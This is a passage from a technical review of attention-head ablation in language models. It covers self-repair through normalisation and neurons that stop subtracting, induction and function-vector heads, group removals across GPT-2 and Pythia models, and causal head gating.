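$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect changes by −0.5, and the stream becomes slightly smaller, so that $S/S'=1.02$. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the head's direct effect because it applies to everything the other parts of the model contributed.

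The stream usually shrinks when a head is removed. Heads that support the right token tend to write in directions where other components also write, so removing one shortens the sum, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resample replacement, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

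Replacing a head's output with zeros can raise the correct token's logit even when the head was supporting it. In the example above, a ratio of 1.05 would raise the logit by 0.05 × 15 − 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.225. Rushing and Nanda found this effect in another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, although for some heads, zeros changed the scale no more than the other replacements did.

Normalisation also makes effects non-additive. For example, a head may write nothing towards the correct token but add to the size of the stream, so that removing it multiplies every logit by 1.02. If the correct token's logit is 15, removing the head raises it by 0.30. If removing other components has already lowered that logit to 5, removing the head raises it by only 0.10. The head's effect is therefore −0.30 in the first case and −0.10 in the second. This difference counts as an interaction of +0.20 between the head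 and the other components, even though they may never exchange information.

This kind of repair multiplies all the logits by the same number, so it can't change which token comes first. It only makes the model more confident, even when it is wrong. It also matters less if we measure a logit difference. Suppose the right token leads its rival by 3 and the head supplies 0.5 of that lead. Removing the head leaves a lead of 2.5, and a ratio of 1.02 restores only 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05.

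### How much of the repair is normalisation?

Rushing and Nanda describe their 30% estimate in two different ways. In their introduction, normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of *self-repair*, but in the experiment it makes up for around 30% of a head's *direct effect*. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, the first would be 0.09 and the second 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

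The 30% figure also depends on how Rushing and Nanda averaged. Dividing by the direct effect produces extreme values on some tokens, so they set percentages below 0 to 0 and those above 100 to 100. This clipping can inflate the average. If normalisation restored 60% of the direct effect on half the tokens and took away 60% on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the clipped average would be 30%. The measured scale ratios show that the mechanism is real, but the reported 30% is best read as "not negligible", which is roughly how Rushing and Nanda treat it.

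The measured amount of repair also depends on what counts as a direct effect. They keep the original scale when they compute it. The recipe from Gould and colleagues swaps the head's output at the very end and then lets the model normalise the result, so the final change of scale is part of the direct effect and no longer counts as repair. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two versions across the heads of GPT-2 small and found that the typical difference was 49% of the typical direct effect.

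They also trained the GPT-2 models to do without this normalisation step, by replacing the division with a fixed constant one place at a time. The models became only slightly worse at predicting text, and the two versions of the direct effect then agreed exactly. But a common shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations did not become more accurate. So normalisation is not the main reason the shortcut fails, and the other non-linear parts of the model must matter too.

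Normalisation explains little of the growth in the name-mover backups. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed throughout GPT-2 small, the backups kept 81% of their growth.

### Neurons that stop subtracting

The second mechanism is the one McGrath and colleagues saw in late MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head removes its 1, but the neuron also stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal subtraction erasure, and the loss of that subtraction anti-erasure.

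They traced this compensation to small numbers of neurons. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When they removed a head from the layer before it, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of the neurons that helped most had lowered the right token's score in the intact model. The most helpful neurons usually changed from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

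The response involves more than a few neurons. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change a little, in both directions, and that these changes mostly cancel. Picking the largest of thousands of changes will always turn up some big ones, and the top few can together exceed the total repair.

### What the average over tokens hides

Most of these results are averages, which describe individual tokens poorly. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. For the same head, the model sometimes compensated for almost none of the head's contribution and sometimes for more than all of it, so removing the head improved the prediction. One head's direct effects were sizeable but had no clear relation to the effect of removing it.

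Some of this scatter may come from the random draw in resample replacement. McGrath and colleagues used 15 draws for each prompt and found that the results varied a lot between draws. Averaging several draws for each token would show how much of the scatter comes from the tokens themselves.

The average over all text is also a poor summary because most heads have little to do on most tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore report much of their evidence for only the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect is largest. What they measure there is a *conditional effect*, the average over inputs of a certain type $C$:

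$$\text{effect}(h\mid C)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,Y_{\text{intact}}(x)-Y_{h\text{ removed}}(x)\;\big|\;x\in C\,\big].$$

The ordinary single-head effect is a weighted average of conditional effects:

$$\text{effect}(h)=P(C)\,\text{effect}(h\mid C)+\big(1-P(C)\big)\,\text{effect}(h\mid \text{not }C).$$

If removing a head worsens predictions by 0.5 on 2% of tokens and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.01. A head whose removal worsens predictions by 0.01 on every token has the same average. The first head may have a specific function, such as completing names, while the second may only contribute slightly to every prediction, but a ranking by average effect would rank them equally.

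A study should report conditional effects when its claim concerns a type of input ("this head completes names"), or when the effect varies too much for the average to describe most inputs. It should also report how common the type is, since 0.5 on 2% of tokens is a very different finding from 0.5 on half of them, and the spread within the type, since the repair varies a lot even among the top 2%.

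The results also depend on how the tokens are chosen. Choosing them by direct effect doesn't use the result of the removal, because the direct effect is measured in the intact model. But it favours tokens where the rest of the model also supports the answer, and on those tokens the stream shrinks most and normalisation repairs most. The results for the top 2% therefore can't be generalised to ordinary tokens. In one of their neuron experiments, Rushing and Nanda instead chose the 2% of cases that the last MLP layer had repaired most. This is a sensible way to study how the layer repairs, but it can't show how often the layer does so.

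### Why would a model repair damage it never meets?

Models don't lose heads in normal use, so the ability to compensate for missing ones seems to waste capacity. McGrath and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that a bad update may sometimes break a component during training, and that training therefore favors models that can work without it.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model may instead compensate for a removed head without any mechanism that exists for repair. On their *iterative inference hypothesis*, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and many layers each reduce whatever error is left in it. Several heads can then correct the same error. An early one usually does, and its output also signals to later heads that the error has been corrected. If we remove the early head, the error remains and a later head corrects it.

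Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for this hypothesis. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when no heads have been removed. These heads also start copying names in the indirect-object task if they receive the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read. Some heads also respond to their own output. The more of one GPT-2 medium head's output Rushing and Nanda added to its input, the less that head wrote towards the answer. However, other heads wrote more, which the hypothesis doesn't obviously predict.

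They also give evidence against the hypothesis. Their anecdotal impression is that previous-token and induction heads aren't repaired. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit depend on several earlier steps in a fixed order, which is hard to describe as repeated small improvements to a draft. The hypothesis may hold for heads that write answers but not for the heads that supply their inputs.

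Other studies fit this idea, although they did not test it on heads. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models still made 72–95% as many correct predictions as the intact models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refines the prediction for the current token, with its layers working largely independently. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes running some layers of trained models repeatedly, with results consistent with gradual refinement.

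Models can also become robust to damage without being trained on it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that further training of GPT-2 small on indirect-object prompts increased the self-repair of name mover 9.9, linearly at first. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied damaged prompts rather than damaged models, and found that small transformers trained only on clean number sequences could still continue sequences with some of the numbers altered.

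### Opposition that is there all along

Two studies from 2026 look for the source of the repair in how newer models behave when intact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers write on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer in the first two-thirds of the model tends to write partly in the opposite direction from the layer just before it. This pattern develops during pretraining.

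They then scaled one layer's output up or down in the input to the next, and the next layer's opposition changed almost linearly. When they removed the earlier output completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which looks like self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented, so it can't be the only source of self-repair.

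Ahmad and colleagues tested smaller units, mostly single neurons, in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict, and the team varied the signal $\lambda$ in those neurons from 1 (normal) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). They described the effect of each later unit $r$ by a straight line:

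$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit helps more as the main signal weakens. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the effects at intermediate values fairly well. This supports the paper's interpretation that compensating units always oppose the main signal, rather than switching on when it weakens.

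The straight line is good evidence against a switch but weaker evidence against iterative inference, because a layer that corrects the remaining error would also respond in proportion to it. The 81 units also aren't a random sample, since the team chose them for writing words about truth or falsehood.

In the responses they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5%. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does. The verdict is also a difference between logits, which a change of scale affects less.

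### Larger models repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into its parts exactly. They went back to indirect-object prompts and zeroed groups of heads that retrieve the right name. If $D$ is the direct contribution they removed, the fall in the logit difference is

$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

$R$ is the repair from heads, such as the negative name movers, that normally suppress the answer but suppress it less after the removal. $B$ is the net change in what all the other heads and MLPs contribute, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits: 0.32 from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components, and the remaining 0.14, roughly, from normalisation.

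They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, removing enough heads from each to take away a similar direct contribution.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

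In the three smaller models, later parts of the model more than made up for the removed heads, so the logit difference in favor of the right name rose slightly. In the three larger models, they made up for less than half of the loss, partly because there was less suppression to release. The suppressing heads normally reduce Pythia-410M's logit difference by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its value, but reduce Pythia-12B's by only 0.2.

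The trend probably doesn't come from using zero as the replacement value, though zero is a harsh choice. Gupta and colleagues also damaged the heads without removing them, by storing the heads' weights with much less precision. In that test, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose unevenly from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. The evidence comes from one narrow task and mostly one model family, with a single trained model at each size.

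Larger models still have backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected heads in Pythia-12B from responding to the damage, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30, even though the net response of all its remaining heads, excluding the suppressors, was only 0.07. The net response may be small because some heads help while others counteract them, but nobody has tested this yet. Most of the helpful response came from 34 heads in Pythia-12B, compared with one in Pythia-1B. If the same is true of other tasks, removing heads one at a time will understate their direct contributions most in small models, and backups will be hardest to find in large ones.

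## Copying repeated text: an audited test of single heads, then whole groups

Self-repair makes the effect of a removal hard to interpret even when a program removes the right head, and some programs remove the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang audited an existing program for GPT-2 small and found that it zeroed after the output projection instead of before it, the mistake described earlier. Using the corrected program, Huang tested single heads on a copying task, with more safeguards than most such studies use. Other researchers have removed whole groups of heads on similar tasks, where the effects of removing individual heads don't reliably predict the effect of removing the group.

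Huang's task repeats a short list of common words, as in "river chair moon apple. river chair moon", and the model should continue with "apple".

### Before or after the output projection

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small supplies 64 of the 768 numbers that go into the output projection. The faulty program zeroed 64 of the projection's outputs instead of one head's 64 inputs. This mistake is easy to make because the projection also outputs 768 numbers, so a slice of 64 looks like one head on either side.

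Suppose a layer has only two heads, and each produces one number. A projection might combine them like this:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}r^1\\r^2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}r^1+2r^2\\3r^1+4r^2\end{bmatrix}.$$

If both heads produce 1, the output is (3, 7). Removing the first head means setting $r^1$ to 0, which gives (2, 4). Setting the first output number to 0 instead gives (0, 7), which removes both heads' contributions to the first number and keeps both their contributions to the second.

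To remove one head, the program has to zero that head's slice of the projection's *input*. Zeroing the matching block of the projection matrix has the same effect, and *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removes heads that way.

Huang measured all 144 heads with both versions. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random lists would also share no heads 84% of the time, so the faulty list was about as useful as a random one. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

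A program with this mistake still runs and changes the model's predictions, so the results look normal. Huang therefore wrote automatic tests that check that removing a head leaves every other head's slice of the projection's input unchanged, and that undoing the removal restores the original output exactly.

### When accuracy has no room to move

GPT-2 small copied the right word on 99.5% of 200 prompts. It answered none of the 200 simple sums in the comparison task correctly, so accuracy on that task couldn't reveal harm from removing heads. Accuracy on the copying task can fall, but only when a removal does enough damage to make the model rank another word first.

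Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases. It averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units) for copying and −7.44 nats for the sums, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.44 and 0.0006. If removing a head lowers the log-probability for copying by 0.41 nats, the typical probability of the right word falls from 0.44 to 0.29, though accuracy may well stay the same.

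An accuracy of 0% can also look more certain than it is. The paper's 95% confidence interval for accuracy on the sums is 0.0% to 0.0%, because it comes from resampling the 200 answers, all of which were wrong. A model that got 1% of such sums right on average would still get all 200 wrong about one time in seven.

A similar floor appears when a group of heads is removed in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026). Removing five heads from the first layer of the model OLMo 1B raised its average loss on a copying test by 1.85 nats, slightly more than the 1.78 from removing all 16 heads in that layer. Xu concludes that the five carry essentially all of the layer's contribution to copying, but the intact model was right on only 1% of the prompts, so it had very little copying ability to lose.

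### Five heads against a thousand random sets

To check that the top heads did not rank highly by luck, Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring anything, chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured them again on the second. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so luck mattered little. However, both halves come from the same generator, so this agreement doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on other kinds of text.

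On the second half, the five heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five, which averaged 0.051. The comparison within layers matters because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a removal can disturb everything that follows. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

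$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

No random set of either kind matched the chosen heads, so both p-values are 1/1001, or about 0.001.

Huang then tested whether these heads matter for copying in particular. Removing them also lowers the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the effect on copying, which leaves a difference of 0.139 nats. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets showed at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

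So there is good evidence that these five heads matter on the copying prompts, but not that they are copying heads. Since GPT-2 small can't do the sums, removing the heads probably disturbs its output there in a general way, perhaps by making a number less likely as the next token. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the chosen heads had an effect of 0.586 nats on copying, of which 0.492 was specific to that task (p = 0.001).

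The 0.412 is the mean of the five heads' separate effects; Huang did not remove the heads together. Each random set was drawn from the 144 effects already measured, so the 1,000 sets required no new measurements. If the effects added, removing all five heads would lower the log-probability by about 2.06 nats, but the experiments on groups give little reason to trust that prediction.

### Induction heads

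None of Huang's five is among the heads that copy most clearly in GPT-2 small. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an *induction head* by two things it does when a random sequence of tokens repeats:

- *Prefix matching:* it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- *Copying:* it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

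Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely to come next. As in the indirect-object circuit, it relies on a previous-token head, which has recorded at "sat" that the word before was "cat".

Olsson and colleagues tested how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They zeroed heads one at a time in small models, holding all attention weights at their values from the intact run, as Aoyama and Wilcox later did.

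Holding attention fixed makes the effects of heads easier to add up. In a model with no MLPs, each head then applies a fixed linear map to its input. Apart from the final normalisation, the logits are a sum over all the paths that information can take through the heads, and removing a head deletes every path through it. Suppose the path through head A alone adds 1 to the correct token's logit, the path through a later head B alone adds 2, and the path through A and then B adds 0.5. Removing A lowers that logit by 1.5, removing B lowers it by 2.5, and removing both lowers it by 3.5. The single effects sum to 4 because they include the shared path twice. Two heads in the same layer share no paths, so their effects on the logits add exactly.

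However, this method hides the effect of any head that works by directing other heads' attention. If we remove a previous-token head but keep the recorded attention weights, the induction head still attends to "sat", even though the information that would have led it there is gone. A previous-token head can therefore be essential for copying, yet removing it can have almost no effect in this test.

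In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues regard their evidence for small models with MLPs as only suggestive. Removing a head might push an MLP's neurons out of their normal range, which does damage even if the head had no role. Or an MLP might work with either of two heads, so that removing just one has no effect. They had no removal results for their largest models.

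Oddly, removing most of the other heads raised their in-context learning score. The score is a difference between two losses, so it can rise because the model gets worse at predicting early tokens, which leaves more room for context to improve later predictions.

### One head is enough

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, show that removing one induction head can reveal very little. They trained a very small model, a two-layer transformer without MLPs, to match an image to one of two labelled examples. All eight heads in its second layer became induction heads to some degree, and the model was right 99.99% of the time. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy to about 98%, and removing any other head changed almost nothing.

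Singh and colleagues then kept one second-layer head and removed the other seven. The strongest head also reached about 98% by itself, and several others did well by themselves. Heads that attended more strongly to the right label tended to perform better, a pattern the usual single-head test had not revealed. The researchers warn that relying only on removals can lead to dismissing heads that do perform a function.

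They call the heads additive because the weaker ones together can make up for the loss of the strongest, but the effects on accuracy are not additive in the sense used here. Removing the strongest head lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and so does removing the other seven. If removing all eight left the model guessing between the two labels, the joint effect would be 50 points and the interaction about +46. Accuracy acts as the cap here, like the capped output in the earlier example of two heads.

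The model has eight such heads, but when Singh and colleagues trained it with only one second-layer head active, it still learned the task, though more slowly. The extra heads may therefore be left over from training, where they sped up learning. That would explain redundancy in models trained without dropout. Language models may not need so many either. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 4 in models of that size with a separate built-in component for copying. The models with that component also copied better.

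### Five induction heads or the whole community

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed larger groups of heads from six language models. (This is not the Wang of the indirect-object study.) Wang identified the groups from the models' weights alone. For each pair of heads in different layers, Wang measured how closely the directions the earlier head writes to align with the directions the later head reads from. An algorithm then sorted the heads into communities whose members are strongly linked. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contains the five heads that score highest on prefix matching.

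Each test prompt is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. Nothing can predict the first block, but a model that copies can predict the second. Wang calls the difference in average loss the induction gain:

$$G=\text{loss on the first block}-\text{loss on the second block}.$$

For GPT-2 small, this gain is 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats. The damage from a removal is the share of the gain that disappears, $1-G_{\text{removed}}/G_{\text{intact}}$. Wang replaced each head's output with its mean over all prompts and positions and let later attention weights change. This test can therefore detect the effect of a previous-token head, unlike the test with fixed attention.

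| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Gain lost | Random sets, median | Random sets, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| All but the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing head 4.11 alone reduced copying by 1.9%, and removing the other 24 heads reduced it by 13.5%. Removing them all together reduced it by 72.9%, which is 57.5 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate reductions. Head 4.11 has the strongest link of its kind to all five induction heads. The likely explanation is that some of the other 24 also pass information about the previous token to the induction heads, so copying fails only when all these sources are removed. Wang did not test this directly.

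Wang writes that removing the whole community does far more damage than removing each part separately does in total. This is true if we divide the community into three parts, whose separate effects sum to 76.2%, compared with a joint effect of 94.7%. If we divide it into the five induction heads and the other 25, the separate effects sum to 133.7%, and the interaction is −39.0 points. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on how we group the 30 heads.

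Most of that negative interaction follows from the measure, because the gain is zero once copying has stopped completely. If removing one part destroys 60.8% of the gain and removing the other destroys 72.9%, removing both can hardly destroy more than 100%, so an interaction of about −34 points is unavoidable. The two parts could also plausibly overlap, since induction heads can't find the right token without the heads that feed them. But we can't tell how much they overlap when the measure is this close to its limit.

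The percentages also depend on measuring the gain on a log scale (nats). With the five induction heads removed, the loss on the repeated block rises from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, so the typical probability of the right token falls from 0.81 to about 1 in 2,000. By that standard, GPT-2 small has practically stopped copying. Yet 39% of the gain remains, because the right token is still about 130 times as probable as in the first block. Accuracy would probably have been near its floor here, hiding the difference between removing five heads and removing 30.

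### The same test in six models

The next table gives the share of the gain lost in each of the six models. The last two columns are medians over five random sets of heads, each the same size as the community. One column uses sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and the other uses sets of heads from outside it.

| Model | Community | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside |
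|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

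Removing the five strongest induction heads has very little effect in GPT-2 medium and large. In the medium model, the typical probability of the right token falls only from 0.82 to 0.54. Wang describes this as compensation, which is plausible, but model size alone doesn't explain it, because the same removal causes a 41.3% drop in Pythia-2.8B, the largest model here. The effect may also be small partly because only five heads were removed. Five is 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large, which may well have many more than five induction heads. Wang's "rest of community" could then include many ordinary induction heads, as well as any heads that a search for induction heads would miss.

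In GPT-2 medium the parts sum to 80.1%, less than the joint effect of 93.4%. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M they overlap. (For the last two models, some of the five heads are outside the community. Counting only those inside it, the parts sum to 132.6% and 110.6%, still more than the whole.)

In Pythia-160M, removing the whole community reduces the gain less than removing all of it except the induction heads. About half of the difference arises because also removing the induction heads slightly improves predictions in the second block, and the other half because it slightly worsens them in the first. Worse predictions in the first block increase the gain without any improvement in copying, a problem that Olsson and colleagues' score shares.

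### How much the random sets can show

The random sets support the results for GPT-2 small and medium well, since removing 30 or 47 random heads destroys only 2% or 3% of the gain. In GPT-Neo-125M, however, removing random sets destroys nearly all of the copying, so the community's 101.3% is no evidence that those heads are special. Wang reports this model as a caveat.

The two kinds of random set give different results for Pythia-2.8B. Its community includes more than half the heads in 17 layers, so those layers don't have enough other heads to form a separate matched set. Half of each matched set, 222 heads, comes from the community itself, and removing the set reduces copying by 90.5%. Removing sets from outside the community reduces it by only 2.9%, but their heads are in different layers. Both comparisons are imperfect, but the second makes it unlikely that removing just any 443 heads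 would have the same effect as removing the community.

In GPT-2 large, removing the community raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, compared with 0.51 in GPT-2 small. With damage that severe, copying may be just one of many abilities the larger model has lost.

The number of random sets also matters. Huang could draw 1,000 of them from effects already known, but measuring the joint effect of a random group requires new runs of the model. Wang used five sets per comparison, so the smallest possible p-value by Huang's formula is 1/6. In the GPT-2 small table, the 24 community heads destroyed 13.5% of the gain, which could easily be chance, since one of the five random sets of 24 heads destroyed 36.1%.

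Xu also compared each effect with those of five random sets of heads and divided it by their standard deviation, though five sets are too few to estimate that well. For one group of heads in OLMo 1B, the rise in loss was 36 standard deviations above the random sets' average. Xu attributes this partly to the random sets happening to give very similar results. For a group in Pythia 1B, the effect of removal was 1.95 standard deviations when measured by loss and 52.5 when measured by the correct token's logit. Xu thinks later parts of the model make up for much of the damage to the loss, and recommends reporting several measures together.

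*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and compared the effect on copying with that of zeroing each of 24 random heads. The effect was clear in three models, each with p = 0.04, the smallest value that 24 comparisons allow. It was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family, although those models have strong induction heads. This fits Wang's results, in which GPT-2 medium and large lose little even when five such heads are removed.

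### When two groups overlap

Several studies had removed induction heads and found that models became worse at learning a task from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, suspected that some of the damage came from heads that also do something else. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They replaced one head's output with its average over normal prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

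The study compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads of each kind. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. But in most models, the function-vector heads still scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing more heads of one kind therefore also removes more heads of the other.

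Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the removals twice, replacing the heads' outputs with their means and measuring accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In the first version they removed the top-scoring induction heads or the top-scoring function-vector heads, regardless of whether they also did the other job. Removing either kind did more harm than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads did the most. In the second version they removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage.

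The likely reason is that the first version attributed to induction heads an effect that came from a few heads in both groups. Suppose we remove 20 induction heads and accuracy falls by 10 points, but two of the 20 are also function-vector heads and cause the whole drop. Although all 20 are induction heads, calling the drop the effect of induction heads would be misleading because the other 18 didn't contribute to it.

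Another possible explanation is that induction heads might help with these tasks in the intact model, but the spared function-vector heads compensate when the induction heads are removed, as the backups do for the name movers. This is consistent with one of Yin and Steinhardt's conclusions, that models can do the tasks reasonably well without induction heads as long as the top function-vector heads remain. To separate the two explanations, one could remove the function-vector heads first, then the induction heads as well, and compare the extra damage with that from removing random heads instead. The results do count against serial dependence, because removing the induction heads should have hurt performance if the function-vector heads needed their output.

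Which group of heads matters more also depends on the outcome measured. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Researchers had called both outcomes "in-context learning", and Yin and Steinhardt think this explains most of the disagreement with earlier work.

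Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the second version of the test on three models with about 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. Removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads caused a larger drop in the improvement from early to late tokens. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with the length of the text, while that from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off.

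One of the three models started with four layers and grew by duplicating its own layers during training. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four layers. When Kapl and colleagues removed large groups of induction heads, this model lost more performance than the one trained in the usual way, though one might expect so many near-copies to help it cope. The researchers did not remove the copies one at a time, so we don't know whether the others can replace any one of them.

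## Scoring heads together: learned gates in Llama 3 and joint removal in a study of sycophancy

Most of the studies so far scored heads one at a time and then removed the highest-scoring heads together. One can also score all the heads at once, so that each head's score depends on which others are present. This avoids some of the problems with single-head effects, but the scores are harder to interpret.

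### A gate on every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, put a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 on every head of a language model, as Voita and colleagues did. A gate of 0 amounts to zero replacement. They train only the gates and keep the model's weights frozen, so no head can learn another's function. The training minimises

$$L(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

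The first part is the usual next-token loss on texts $y$ that complete prompts $x$, and it requires no matched prompts or chosen wrong answer. In the second part, $\sigma^{-1}(g)=\ln\frac{g}{1-g}$ rises as a gate opens. Nam and colleagues clip it so that it has only a small effect on each gate.

The nudge is there because a gate near 1 is ambiguous. The head may be necessary, or it may make no difference, in which case nothing pushed the gate away from 1. The method therefore trains the gates three times:

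1. Train with $\lambda=0$ to get a common starting point.
2. From there, train with $\lambda>0$, which nudges gates open. Call the result $G^+$.
3. From the same starting point, train with $\lambda<0$, which nudges gates shut. Call the result $G^-$.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

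A head is facilitating if its gate stays open despite the nudge to shut, interfering if its gate stays shut despite the nudge to open, and irrelevant if its gate follows the nudge. For example, a head with $G^+=0.97$ and $G^-=0.04$ scores 0.04 for facilitation, 0.03 for interference and 0.93 for irrelevance.

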